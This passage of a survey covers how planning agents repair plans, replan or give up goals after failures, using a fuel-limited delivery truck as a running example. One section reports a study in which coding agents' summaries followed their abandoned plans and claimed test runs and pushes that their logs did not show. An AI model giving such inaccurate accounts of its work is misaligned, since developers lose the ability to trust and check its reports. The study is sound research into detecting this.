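Fuel use can exceed the forecast without putting the plan at risk. Suppose the truck had left the depot with 30 litres and burned 6 on the way to A when the forecast was 4. It would have used much more than expected, but it would still have 24 litres for a route that needs 15. Zaidins and colleagues draw this distinction for plan repair, separating an anomaly (an unexpected observation) from a predicted failure. An anomaly is a reason to check the plan again, and the agent needs to consider dropping a goal only if the check shows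 a problem.

The main method completed 98 per cent of missions at the lowest resource level, compared with 92.5 per cent for the alternative. Across all levels, it earned 10.5 per cent more reward. The alternative removed nearly as many goals as it added, and it removed more when resources were more plentiful, whereas a sensible rule should remove fewer. Harris and colleagues suggest that it may have been dropping goals and then adding them back.

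### When editing the plan drops too much

The system of Harris and colleagues also did well against OPTIC, a leading oversubscription planner, in a test that covered only adding goals. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed the uncertainty about resource use, made five initial goals compulsory, and let both systems add up to five more. Their system achieved 93.2 per cent of OPTIC's reward per unit of battery. OPTIC earned 3.3 per cent more reward and used 2.6 per cent less battery, but it found a plan within an hour in 90 per cent of cases, while their system found one in every case.

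The system was less reliable when it had to remove goals. In a separate comparison, it found a plan in 46.2 per cent of cases, compared with 85.2 per cent for replanning from scratch. Replanning took 18 seconds longer on average, mostly because it sometimes ran until its two-minute limit. When Harris and colleagues counted only successful runs, the difference was 0.13 seconds.

This can happen with the truck. Suppose the driver starts with the route A–C–B–depot, which needs 15 litres, and removes the delivery to B. The system deletes an action only if nothing left in the plan relies on it, so the drive from C to B has to stay because the next drive starts at B. The system also deletes actions between two identical states, such as a trip out and back that no longer has a purpose, but this route never returns to an earlier state. The truck would therefore still go through B and need 15 litres.

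Removing the delivery to C doesn't help either. If the truck has to return to the depot, the route could still need too much fuel even after the system deletes both deliveries. A planner that started from scratch with the reduced goal would use the direct road from C to the depot and deliver to C using 10 litres.

An agent that correctly concludes that its full goal is infeasible can still give up more than it needs to. To find the smallest sacrifice, it also needs good plans for the reduced goals, so after editing its plan to drop one goal, it should try replanning before it drops another.

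All these experiments took place in simulation. Harris and colleagues expect the method to work best with many largely independent goals, since the system can then make small changes. If it can remove only one goal, it may have to drop something valuable because of a slight shortage.

### Finding a goal that nobody listed

An agent may also need a substitute goal that isn't on any list. In *Generating Replanning Goals Through Multi-Objective Optimization in Response to Execution Observation*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2023) proposed GREPLAN, a method that generates such goals during execution. They designed it for a system that plans for other agents and watches them carry out the plans. When an agent departs from its plan, the system may suggest a new goal as well as a new plan, because the original goal may now be impossible or take far more resources to achieve.

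GREPLAN considers all the goals within a "perimeter" of the original one. Some limit is necessary because the number of possible goals grows quickly. The truck and the two remaining packages could each end up at any of four places, which gives 4³ = 64 final arrangements. Only ten of these differ from the original goal in at most one location, counting the original itself. With 20 places, there would be 8,000 arrangements, of which 58 differ in at most one location.

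The method then weighs the distance between the new goal and the old one, how well the new goal fits the actions already taken, and the cost of a plan to reach it. The user can change the weights to obtain different goals. Pozanco and colleagues tested GREPLAN on several planning benchmarks and concluded that it produced appropriate new goals when execution departed from the plan.

A simplified version for the truck shows how much the weights matter. We measure the distance between goals by how far each package and the truck end up from where they should be, in litres of fuel over the open roads. For now, we ignore the actions already taken. The last two columns add this distance to the plan's cost, first with equal weights and then with double weight on distance. Lower totals are better.

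| New goal | Distance | Fuel | Equal weights | Double weight on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to C, return with B's goods | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Deliver to C, leave B's goods there, return | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Deliver to B, return with C's goods | 5 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Deliver to both, stop at B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Return at once with everything | 10 | 4 | 14 | 24 |

With equal weights, the best choice is to go home without making either delivery. This is true even with 16 litres in the tank. The original goal has a distance of 0 but needs 15 litres, so its total is 15, compared with 14 for going straight home. The agent would therefore give up two feasible deliveries to save fuel. Doubling the weight on distance prevents this, but then three goals tie for first place.

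Fit with past actions is most useful when a system is watching someone else. Suppose a navigation system directs a driver to one car park, but the driver passes it and heads towards another. The route so far is evidence of where the driver wants to go, so the system should probably suggest the second car park even if the first is closer to the original destination.

An agent that already knows what its operator wants has less reason to consider its past actions when choosing a goal. The fuel the truck burned on the way to A is gone whichever goal the driver chooses next. Past actions still matter if they have changed what is possible or created obligations, for instance if the driver has phoned the customer at C to say the goods are on their way. But it would be a mistake to count the effort itself in favour of a goal.

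### What a distance between goals leaves out

The three goals tied in the table would affect the customer at B very differently. One delivers the goods today, another lets the customer collect them from C, and the third sends them back to the depot. The distance measure counts 5 litres for each, and counts a misplaced truck the same as a misplaced package.

We could weight each package and the truck differently, but we would then have to decide how much each delivery and the truck's return matter. A method that measures distance therefore doesn't require a list of substitute goals, but it still requires much of the information that an oversubscription planner does.

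A distance can also depend on the same false belief that made the plan fail. On the original map, A is closest to B at 4 litres, while C and the depot are both 5 litres away. An agent using that map would conclude that A is the best substitute place to leave B's goods. But with the bridge closed, the customer would have to go through the depot to reach A, which takes 9 litres each way.

Even an accurate measure of the distance between two goals may not match the value lost by switching from one to the other. Harris and colleagues assume that a partial dataset is worth nothing, so collecting 95 per cent of the data would be close to the original goal but no better than collecting none. A distant goal can also be just as valuable as the original. If the customer at B needs a heater by tonight, an identical heater from a supplier on the same side of the river would serve just as well, but a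 measure based on the locations of the truck's packages would count this as a complete failure to deliver.

Goals can depend on one another in ways that neither distances nor simple sums of values capture. If the customers at B and C are expecting two halves of the same machine, delivering one half may be worth nothing, but the calculation at the start of this section would give it 20 or 30 points. To represent this correctly, someone would have to assign a value to the two deliveries together.

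### Letting people move the goals

An agent could let people adjust its goals directly instead of putting all this into numbers. Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, studied this approach in systems where a person and a program plan together. They proposed an interface that presents planning as adjusting goals to fit the available resources and the changing situation, whereas most such systems treat it as a search through possible actions.

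Users see a visual representation of the problem, where they can create goals, assign resources to them and shift them along various dimensions as conditions change. They can also restructure earlier plans. They don't need to understand the underlying technology, even if the program still uses search to find the actions.

Cox and Zhang compared how well users performed with an interface that presented planning as search and one that presented it as moving goals. Many users did better with the goal-based interface. This suggests that people can often make useful decisions about goals without following the planner's reasoning about actions.

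Users who do better overall could still lower some goals that a better plan would have reached, and an interface that makes goals easy to change may encourage this. Showing the best plan for the original goal alongside the alternatives could help prevent it. A dispatcher with 16 litres in the truck would then see that both deliveries are still possible before deciding whether to cancel one.

With 14 litres, the driver could phone the dispatcher and describe the three options. A dispatcher with the authority to change the order could compare "both customers served, truck at B overnight" with "B served, truck home" without assigning points to either. The underwater vehicle spends months at sea with little or no contact, so the scientist has to decide what each dataset is worth before the vehicle leaves.

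## What goes wrong when a goal is changed too soon or too late?

An agent whose plan has failed can err by giving up a goal that a repaired plan would have reached, or by continuing to pursue a goal that no plan can reach. To compare how many points each error loses, suppose again that the deliveries to B and C are worth 30 and 20 points and that each litre of fuel subtracts 1. Suppose also that having the truck home tonight is worth 40.

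With 16 litres at A, the driver can make both deliveries and get home on 15 litres, for a total of 75 points. A driver who drops the delivery to B earns 50, and so loses 25 points by giving up too soon. With 14 litres, the driver can't complete the full round, and the best option is to deliver to B and return, for 56 points. A driver who sets out on the 15-litre route anyway makes both deliveries but gets stuck at B, for 40 points. A driver who waits all day for the bridge to open makes neither delivery, doesn't get home and earns nothing. Persisting too long therefore loses 16 points in the first case and 56 in the second.

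The dispatcher is also more likely to notice when the driver persists too long than when the driver gives up too soon. If the truck doesn't come home, someone will look for it, though perhaps too late to send another truck to the customers. If a delivery is missing, the dispatcher hears, truthfully, that the bridge was closed and may not ask whether there was another route. The driver doesn't find out either, because nobody tries the 15-litre route. Giving up too soon is harder to correct because the agent usually doesn't see evidence of its mistake, as it usually would if it persisted too long.

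### When a committed agent may let go

An agent's *commitment* is its disposition to keep a goal or plan until a stated condition for dropping it is met. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) analysed intention by spelling out these conditions. Their basic notion is a *persistent goal*. According to a 1994 review of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to become true eventually, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes that p has come true or never will.

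A failed plan doesn't by itself meet either condition, so the driver can't drop a goal just because the bridge is closed. But both conditions depend on what the agent believes, so a driver with 16 litres who tries two detours and wrongly concludes that no route works may give up the round without breaking the commitment.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares three strategies for deciding when to drop an intention (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions). An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention only while it is still one of its goals. The table shows what each agent would do with the full delivery round once the bridge has closed.

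| Situation at A | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 litres, and the driver knows that no route works | Keeps the full round | Gives it up | Gives it up |
| 16 litres, but the driver wrongly believes that no route works | Keeps the full round | Gives it up | Gives it up |
| 16 litres, and the driver no longer has the goal of serving B because the customer has cancelled | Still goes to B | Still goes to B | Drops B |

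Blind commitment prevents the driver from giving up too soon, but it leads to a false belief when the goal is infeasible. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded. The driver cannot make the delivery with 14 litres, so to satisfy the theory, the driver would have to believe falsely that it had been made.

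Rao and Georgeff prove a weaker result for single-minded agents. Such an agent will come to believe it has succeeded if, until then, it goes on believing that success is possible. They point out that an agent can't control whether this condition holds. They suggest that an agent could reasonably be expected to keep its beliefs as it acts "in a world free of surprises", but an agent whose plan has just failed isn't in such a world.

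The two theories also differ about an agent that doesn't know whether its goal is feasible. In Rao and Georgeff's notation, a single-minded agent keeps its intention to achieve φ until

BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ),

which means until it believes φ, or until it lacks the belief that some course of events leads to φ. Suppose the driver has to leave before checking every route and has no view on whether one works. This condition releases the driver from the full round, but the definition of a persistent goal doesn't, because the driver doesn't believe that the round is impossible. A planner that runs out of time leaves an agent in the same position. Requiring a belief that the goal is impossible gives better protection against dropping it too soon.

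An agent can also use different strategies for its goals and its plans. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so it may change its goals but won't reconsider a plan once it has chosen one. After an execution failure, the opposite combination is usually more useful. The driver should readily abandon the planned tour but keep the goal of making the deliveries.

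### Bold and cautious agents

Commitment also affects how often an agent reconsiders its options. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan first, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff compared such agents in 1991, using a simple version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent fills holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. They found that commitment could improve performance.

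In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended their work in a richer Tileworld. Tiles and holes had shapes, and the agent earned more points when a tile matched its hole. The agent also had to stockpile tiles and keep itself fueled. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 time steps.

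The table compares the most and least committed agents. The t statistic is the difference between their average scores, divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. A positive value means the most committed agent did better on average.

| Rate of change | t |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 |
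| 40 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The committed agent did better at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. In a slow world, an agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts performance more, but so does ignoring new options, because the agent can complete only a small share of its tasks and needs to take the chances it gets. At the fastest rate, both agents did very badly. Pollack also found that increasing commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point, and that reducing it eventually stopped doing further harm.

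These results are a reason for an agent not to reconsider its goals after every surprise, but they don't show how long it should pursue a goal that may have become infeasible. In Tileworld, an agent that reconsiders weighs new opportunities against its current plan, which takes time it could have spent carrying tiles. The driver at the bridge only has to work out whether any route still reaches the existing goal. So an agent can be bold about its goals while often checking that its plan can still reach them.

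### Conditions that a programmer writes

In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham built commitment into a programming language called CANPLAN2. In their example, an agent wants to quench its thirst and sets out to buy a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and still has bottles of water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a widely cited agent language, might drop the goal of quenching its thirst because its plan is stuck. One written in CANPLAN, the predecessor of CANPLAN2, might wait indefinitely for more soda. One written in CANPLAN2 gives up on soda and buys water.

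A programmer writes a goal in CANPLAN2 as Goal(φs, !e, φf), where φs is the condition for success, !e triggers the plans for achieving it, and φf is the condition for giving up. In each cycle, the agent takes one step of a plan, takes in any new information from its surroundings, and then drops every goal for which it now believes φs or φf. Sardina and Padgham proved that an agent that starts without any such goals will never have one at the end of a cycle. It therefore won't keep pursuing a goal that is achieved or impossible according to these conditions and its beliefs.

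The agent also has some protection against giving up too soon. When a plan gets stuck, the agent looks for other ways to reach the same subgoal before trying another way to reach the higher goal. If a top-level goal has a success condition and no plan for it can proceed at the moment, the agent keeps the goal and waits.

How well this works depends on what the programmer writes for φf. If the truck's failure condition is "the bridge is closed", the language will make the agent abandon the round at A even with 16 litres, which is enough to finish. If the condition is "the tank holds less fuel than the rest of the round requires", the agent will continue with 16 litres and stop with 14. If the condition never becomes true, the agent may wait at the bridge indefinitely.

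CANPLAN2 can detect on its own that some goals have no solution. If a programmer requests lookahead planning, the agent abandons the task when it finds no complete plan among its methods. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that CANPLAN2 doesn't repair these plans when they fail. They also note that an agent can persist too long with a goal if it always has a plan it can carry out but none ever succeeds.

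### The mortar agent's trigger

MIDCA, the agent that builds towers with mortar, has no failure condition of this kind. It changes a goal when its planner returns no plan, and that helped it score points when mortar was scarce. MIDCA's developers describe what happens when the agent wants a tower of four blocks with three mortared joints but has only one piece of mortar:

1. The lower layer selects the goal, and its planner returns no plan.
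2. The upper layer expects every planning attempt to produce a plan, so it treats this as an anomaly.
3. The upper layer adopts an aim of its own, which is that the lower layer should have an achievable goal.
4. It chooses the action "transform goal", which removes the mortar requirement from two of the joints.
5. The planner finds a plan for the weaker tower.

Failing to find a plan is weak evidence that the goal is infeasible, but the agent also checks that resources for the goal are limited before weakening it. If the planner failed while mortar was plentiful, the agent could not weaken the goal.

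But this precondition tests only for a shortage, not for whether the agent could get more of the resource. If there were more mortar in a nearby shed, the rule would still let the agent weaken the tower instead of fetching the mortar. A shortage also doesn't always make the goal infeasible, as the truck with 16 litres shows.

The aim in step 3 is also too easy to satisfy, because any sufficiently weak goal is achievable, such as building a tower without mortar or building no tower at all. The developers write the aim as achievable(cg₁), where cg₁ is the original goal. Taken literally, this would require the agent to make the original goal achievable, for instance by finding mortar. Replacing that goal does not make it achievable, but the agent still treats the aim as satisfied.

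The agent can generalise a goal repeatedly, so it needs a limit. The developers set one by arranging goals in a hierarchy, in which "A is on B with mortar" falls under the more general "A is on B". The agent can generalise a goal only if the hierarchy contains a more general one. The stopping point therefore depends on how the developers arranged the goals, which may have little to do with what the tower is for.

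A better limit would come from the person who wants the tower, who might accept one joint without mortar but not two. With only one piece of mortar, the agent could then not achieve any acceptable goal, and it should stop and report this instead of building a tower that nobody can use. Similarly, the dispatcher could let the driver postpone one delivery but not both.

### Restoring a goal

MIDCA's developers also define the inverse operation, which makes a goal more specific when the agent has surplus resources. If more mortar arrives, the agent can change "A is on B" back to "A is on B with mortar".

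However, the agent needs to remember what it was originally asked to do. When MIDCA changes a goal, the new version replaces the old one on its list, so the agent can't tell from the list whether it weakened a goal or the goal was always weak. An agent with plenty of mortar might then cement together a tower that someone wanted to take apart the next day.

Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* avoids this problem by giving the agent two lists, one of the requests people have made and one of the goals it is pursuing now. The agent drops a goal it believes is impossible, but the request stays on record. If the agent later concludes that it was mistaken, it can take up the goal again.

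Shapiro and Brewka's framework considers all the requests together, because goals that are feasible separately may not be feasible in combination. The agent goes through the requests in order of priority and accepts each one it believes is compatible with those it has already accepted. The truck with 14 litres has three requests left: deliver to B, deliver to C, and return to the depot tonight. It can satisfy any two of them but not all three. If the dispatcher ranks the return first, then C, then B, the agent keeps the return and the delivery to C.

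Now suppose that the fuel gauge was wrong and the tank held 16 litres. The driver discovers this at C, with 11 litres left. Going home through B takes 10, so the delivery to B is feasible again and goes back on the list of current goals. An agent that had deleted the request would drive home with B's goods undelivered.

A dropped goal may be recoverable only for a short time. If the driver had noticed the error after going from C to the depot, the tank would have held only 6 litres, too little for the 10-litre trip to B and back. An agent that has dropped a goal because of an uncertain belief should therefore check that belief before taking a step that makes the goal impossible to recover.

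### Whose goal is it?

Shapiro and Brewka's two lists also separate the agent's authority to decide what it can do from the authority of the person who made the request to decide what they still want. The agent can set a request aside because it believes the request is impossible, but the request stands until that person cancels it.

The agent doesn't need permission to replace a goal that it chose only as a means. For example, it can switch from soda to water if it only wanted to quench its own thirst, but if a person sent it out for soda, that person may not want water.

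Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) argue in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* that an autonomous system shouldn't have to wait for a human to supply new goals when something goes wrong. Their agent ranks responses to a crisis first, then goals that preserve the agent or its resources, and then the tasks it was asked to do.

They tested this in a simulated underwater survey of 25 cells, with a limit of 600 time units. When a remora (a fish that clings to animals and vehicles) attaches to the vehicle, the agent adopts the goal of shaking it off by gliding backwards, then finishes surveying the cell. The new goal takes priority over the survey but also makes the survey possible, so the scientists would probably not object.

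The agent's response to blockades is more doubtful. The vehicle can get past some blockades by diving or rising, but it has to stop and inspect a blockade to find out whether it can get past. In Kondrakunta and colleagues' example, the agent meets its first blockade, judges the threat to be low, and goes to a different cell without inspecting the blockade, so it may have skipped a cell it could have reached.

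Moving on seems to have worked well overall. Across 300 trials, the agent outperformed one that ignored unexpected events and another that chose its responses at random. By the end, it roughly matched an agent in a world without such events. But the comparison didn't include an agent that inspected every blockade. Also, the score was the percentage of goals achieved, so it wouldn't show whether the agent had skipped the cell that mattered most to the scientists.

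Kondrakunta and colleagues also propose that an agent without enough resources should hand goals over to another agent before it considers changing them. This preserves the goal for the person who set it. If the truck has only 14 litres, a dispatcher who can send another van to B doesn't need to disappoint the customer.

### Asking, and what to do while waiting

If there is no other van, the driver can phone the dispatcher to choose among the reduced goals. But asking works only if the driver has already looked for a way to repair the plan. A dispatcher who hears only that the bridge is closed may agree to drop B too soon, even if the truck has enough fuel to serve everyone.

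Most plan repairs don't require permission, because the goal stays the same. The exception is a repair that disrupts someone who was relying on the old plan. An agent that asks about every repair wastes time and teaches people to approve its requests without reading them.

If the dispatcher takes an hour to reply, the driver has to decide what to do in the meantime. Two of the three main options start with driving to C, but going there now would rule out one of the dispatcher's options before the driver hears the answer. The truck has 14 litres at A and would reach C with 9, and delivering to B and then going home takes 10.

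Driving to the depot lets the driver make progress while leaving the dispatcher to choose among all three options. The truck would arrive with 10 litres, which is enough to deliver to B and return, to deliver to C and return, or to deliver to both and stop at B. For the options that could have started with C, going to the depot first uses 4 extra litres.

Asking is harder for an underwater vehicle. Kondrakunta and colleagues use vehicles that surface to communicate on a regular schedule, or when something forces them to interrupt their work. A vehicle that surfaces to ask a question loses survey time, and one that waits for its next scheduled contact may miss the opportunity in question. The agent therefore has to act within limits that people set before the mission, then report at the next contact what it changed.

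An agent has the strongest case for changing a goal alone when waiting would do significant harm and people can reverse the change later. If the change is irreversible and nobody has authorised it, even a slow reply may be worth waiting for. Reporting the change afterwards is useful only if the report makes clear that the goal was changed and people can still do something about it.

### When the report follows the old plan

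Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied how coding agents report their work. These agents are language-model systems that edit files, run commands and then write a summary for the developer. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, a log of what it did, and its final report. All three records were available for 2,327 sessions.

They converted each record into a sequence of general action types, such as reading, writing and executing. If P is the plan and L is the log, the divergence between them is

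Div = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both in the same order. For a report R, they then calculated

Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|.

A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. (They call this score "repair", but it has nothing to do with plan repair.)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits the file. It then reports the edit and the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so the divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

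Reports didn't generally favour the plan. The median score was 0, and 38.7 per cent of sessions had a positive score. But scores were higher in sessions where the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.548. In a regression, the score was on average 0.771 higher with complete divergence than with none, and 0.731 higher after controlling for the lengths of the three records.

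Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the score can't be positive. The score can be higher when the plan and the log diverge more. But the definitions don't require it to be positive, and in the sessions with the greatest divergence, the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

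The study doesn't distinguish plan repair from goal change. An agent can depart from its plan and still do everything the developer asked, and divergence didn't predict whether the developer later modified or removed the agent's code. The sequences are also crude, since a typical report contained only four claims about a session of 59 actions. The results show that reports are a less reliable record of changes when more has changed, but not that agents were hiding goals they had dropped.

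Individual cases show how a dropped goal could go unnoticed. One agent reported that all tests passed, although its log contained no test run. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, but its log showed no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge such claims, then checked a sample by hand and found that the model had been too lenient towards the agents. They therefore draw no conclusion about how common unsupported claims are.

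They recommend showing developers the plan and the log alongside the report, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. In the truck example, a driver's report that the round is finished doesn't establish that B received its goods, so the dispatcher could make the same check by comparing each part of the goal with the signed delivery notes and the truck's location.

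## What rule should choose between repair, replanning and giving up the goal?

A simple rule is to try the mildest response first. Roberts and colleagues present the choices for their drifting vehicle in this order: repair the plan, make a new plan if no repair is possible or desired, defer the goal, and finally abandon it for another. An agent that follows this order looks for other ways to reach its goal before it considers changing the goal. At A with 16 litres, it would find the 15-litre route and make both deliveries.

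Trying repair before replanning wastes time when repair is slow or unlikely to work. Suppose a repair attempt takes r seconds and succeeds with probability q, while replanning takes p seconds and always succeeds. Trying repair first takes r + (1 − q)p seconds on average, which is less than p only if q is greater than r/p. If a repair attempt takes half as long as replanning, it has to succeed more than half the time to save time on average.

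In the itinerary tests with two or three disruptions, repair took 20.2 seconds on average and replanning took 6.5. An agent that tried one and switched to the other if it failed would solve the same cases in either order. If the averages also hold for cases where the first approach fails, the agent would need about 21 seconds per case starting with repair and about 8 starting with replanning. But repair changed about seven fewer bookings and activities per trip, so whether the extra 13 seconds are worth it depends on how much those changes matter to the traveller.

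An agent that follows the order can also waste time on a pointless goal. If the customer at B has cancelled, the driver should drop B at once instead of looking for a way to get there.

Roberts and colleagues also outline a more general rule, in which the agent chooses the response with the highest expected reward over time. The agent records each goal's priority, its stage in the lifecycle and its "inertia", a bias against changing that stage because of earlier commitments. Inertia depends partly on the resources the agent has committed. Counting those resources is sensible only if a change would waste bookings or supplies that the agent could still use. Roberts and colleagues don't supply the rewards or the probabilities, so an agent can't apply the rule to a particular case until someone adds them.

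### A rule for an underwater vehicle

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021), in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, tested a much simpler rule in the simulated underwater survey with remoras and blockades, where the vehicle has to find "hot spots" where many tagged fish gather. When something unexpected hinders its current goal, the agent chooses between a new goal that deals with the problem and the next survey goal on its list. It works out which of its goals the problem affects, and if the next survey goal is among them, it deals with the problem first. Otherwise it moves on to the next survey goal.

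A remora clinging to the vehicle halves its speed everywhere, which affects every survey goal, so the agent shakes the remora off. A blockade between two cells affects only some goals, so the agent surveys a different cell.

Kondrakunta and colleagues compared this agent with one that always moved on and one that always dealt with the problem. Each agent ran 100 trials from different starting points, with a single hot spot to find. The table shows how many times each agent found the hot spot, inferred from the reported recall. The F1 score, in brackets, also accounts for false reports and has a maximum of 1.

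| Problems | Always move on | Always deal with it | Check which goals it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | 62 (0.760) | 67 (0.766) | 84 (0.908) |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | 54 (0.697) | 65 (0.765) | 79 (0.872) |

The rule clearly beat both fixed habits, although all the trials used the same distribution of fish and none used a real vehicle. But it doesn't account for how long each choice would take. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that near the end of a mission, surveying one more cell may be better than spending the remaining time on a remora. An agent following the rule would still remove the remora, because it affects every survey goal.

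The rule also leaves out plan repair. It assumes that the agent can't continue with its current goal and covers only the choice between two replacements. An agent that found a way around the blockade could still survey the original cell, but none of the three agents looked for one before choosing a new goal.

### Three payoffs

Tewari compares repair, replanning and giving up on a single scale. The comparison depends on the *depth* of the damage, d, which is the share of the remaining actions in the validation footprint (the broken actions and everything that relies on them). If a failure puts 6 of 30 remaining actions in the footprint, d = 0.2. The payoffs are

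repair: U_R(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n

replanning: U_P = V − c_P − σ δ_P n

abandoning: U_A = W.

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and n is the number of remaining actions. Replanning achieves V but uses resources worth c_P. Repair uses resources worth c_R(d), where d is the depth of the damage. It may also produce a worse plan because it stays close to the old one, and Δ(d) is the value lost that way. Repair's drawbacks (resources used, lost quality and distance from the old plan) all grow with d.

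The terms with σ represent the disruption to anyone who relied on the old plan. δ_R(d) and δ_P are the plan-stability distances (actions dropped plus actions added) for repair and replanning, each divided by n, and σ is the penalty per unit of distance. W is the value of the "outside option", which is what the agent can get by dropping or changing the goal.

The threshold result holds because the payoff from repair starts at V and falls as the damage depth d increases, while the other two payoffs stay the same. So if V is greater than W, repair is best up to a certain depth. Beyond that depth, the agent should replan if U_P is at least W and abandon the goal if it isn't. If σ is high enough, repair beats replanning at every depth, which Tewari calls "stability lock-in".

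### A plan with thirty actions

Tewari's baseline example has 30 remaining actions and a goal worth 40. Replanning costs 3 and has a distance of 0.8 per action. Repair costs 6d^1.2, loses 8d^1.5 in quality and has a distance of 0.25d per action. The outside option is worth 30.

At σ = 0.25, replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 30 = 31, which is more than the outside option, so the agent never abandons the goal. If half the plan is in the footprint, repair loses 2.8 to lower quality, 2.6 to making the repair and 0.9 to disruption, which leaves 33.6. Repair is better than replanning until d reaches about 0.65.

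At σ = 0.35, replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 0.35 × 0.8 × 30 = 28.6, which is less than the outside option. The agent now repairs the plan if d is below about 0.68 and abandons the goal if d is above that.

| Damage | Repair at σ = 0.25 | Best response | Repair at σ = 0.35 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 actions (d = 0.2) | 38.0 | Repair | 37.9 | Repair |
| 15 actions (d = 0.5) | 33.6 | Repair | 33.2 | Repair |
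| 24 actions (d = 0.8) | 28.2 | Replan | 27.6 | Abandon |

The agent switches from replanning to abandoning its goal at σ ≈ 0.29. A designer who raises σ to discourage plan changes may therefore cause the agent to drop goals that a new plan would reach.

### Why giving up looks cheap

This happens because the model penalizes the disruption that a new plan causes but not the disruption that giving up causes. In the delivery example, it penalizes taking a different route to B, which the customer may not even notice, but not cancelling the delivery, which leaves the customer with nothing.

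Suppose that abandoning the goal carried the same penalty per action. Dropping all 30 actions is a distance of 30, so at σ = 0.35 the penalty would be 10.5 and abandoning would be worth 19.5, much less than the 28.6 for replanning. The agent would repair the plan up to a depth of about 0.75 and replan beyond that. Raising σ further would never make it abandon the goal, because replanning has a distance of only 24.

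A full charge for disruption isn't always right either. Tewari's outside option includes escalating to a human, decomposing the goal differently and giving up. A driver who phones the dispatcher hasn't yet disrupted anyone, and the main drawback may be the wait for an answer. Switching to a smaller goal disrupts the people who needed the part that the driver drops, while giving up entirely disrupts everyone who relied on the result. These options need separate payoffs. The agent can value a substitute goal with the same kind of calculation used to choose among reduced deliveries for the truck with 14 litres.

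### When repair or replanning may fail

The basic model also leaves out the chance that replanning fails. In an extended version, repair succeeds with probability q_R and replanning with probability q_P. If repair fails, the agent tries replanning, and if replanning fails, it takes the outside option. An agent that tries repair first therefore follows the simple order, and the extended model can show when this is worthwhile.

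This example uses the baseline at σ = 0.25 again and assumes that replanning is certain to succeed. At a depth of 0.5, attempting a repair lowers the agent's total by 2.6. If the repair works, the total before that deduction is 36.2, compared with 31 from replanning. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is more than 2.6/5.2, or about 50 per cent. This threshold is 11 per cent at a depth of 0.2 and 78 per cent at 0.6.

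The same reasoning applies to replanning when the agent doesn't know whether a new plan exists. In the baseline, a successful new plan is worth 34 before the cost of planning, which is 4 more than the outside option. Since planning costs 3, the agent should look for a new plan only if its chance of success is more than 3/4. If the outside option were worth 10 instead of 30, any chance above 1/8 would be enough.

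So a high value for W can lead an agent to give up without looking for a new plan. That may be reasonable if the outside option is nearly as good as the goal. But if W is high only because the designer left out the customer's disappointment, the agent will wrongly drop a feasible goal, and the mistake won't show up in its calculations.

### One broken action

The structure of a plan affects how often a small failure causes deep damage. The average footprint of one broken action is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions in the plan and R is the number of pairs in which one action relies on another, directly or indirectly. If 30 actions form a single chain, the average footprint is 15.5 actions, compared with 5.5 if they form three independent chains of ten.

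The averages understate how much the agent's best response differs between the two plans. In the single chain, a failure at the first action puts all 30 actions in the footprint, while a failure at the last affects only that one. In the baseline at σ = 0.25, the agent should replan when the footprint contains 20 or more actions, which happens if any of the chain's first 11 actions fails. With three chains, a single failure affects at most ten actions, so the agent should always repair the plan. At σ = 0.35, a single failure can lead the agent to abandon the goal in the long chain but not in the three short ones.

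Tewari suggests rewarding planners for producing plans with fewer dependencies. This can't help the truck much, since each drive has to start where the last one ended.

The truck example also shows that the footprint can mislead, because it is only an upper limit on the damage. At A, d was 1, yet the successful repair kept both deliveries. If the agent responds by replanning, the overestimate does little harm, because a fresh search can find the same route. But if W is greater than the value of a new plan, the agent may abandon a goal it could have reached with a modest repair.

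### Who relies on the plan?

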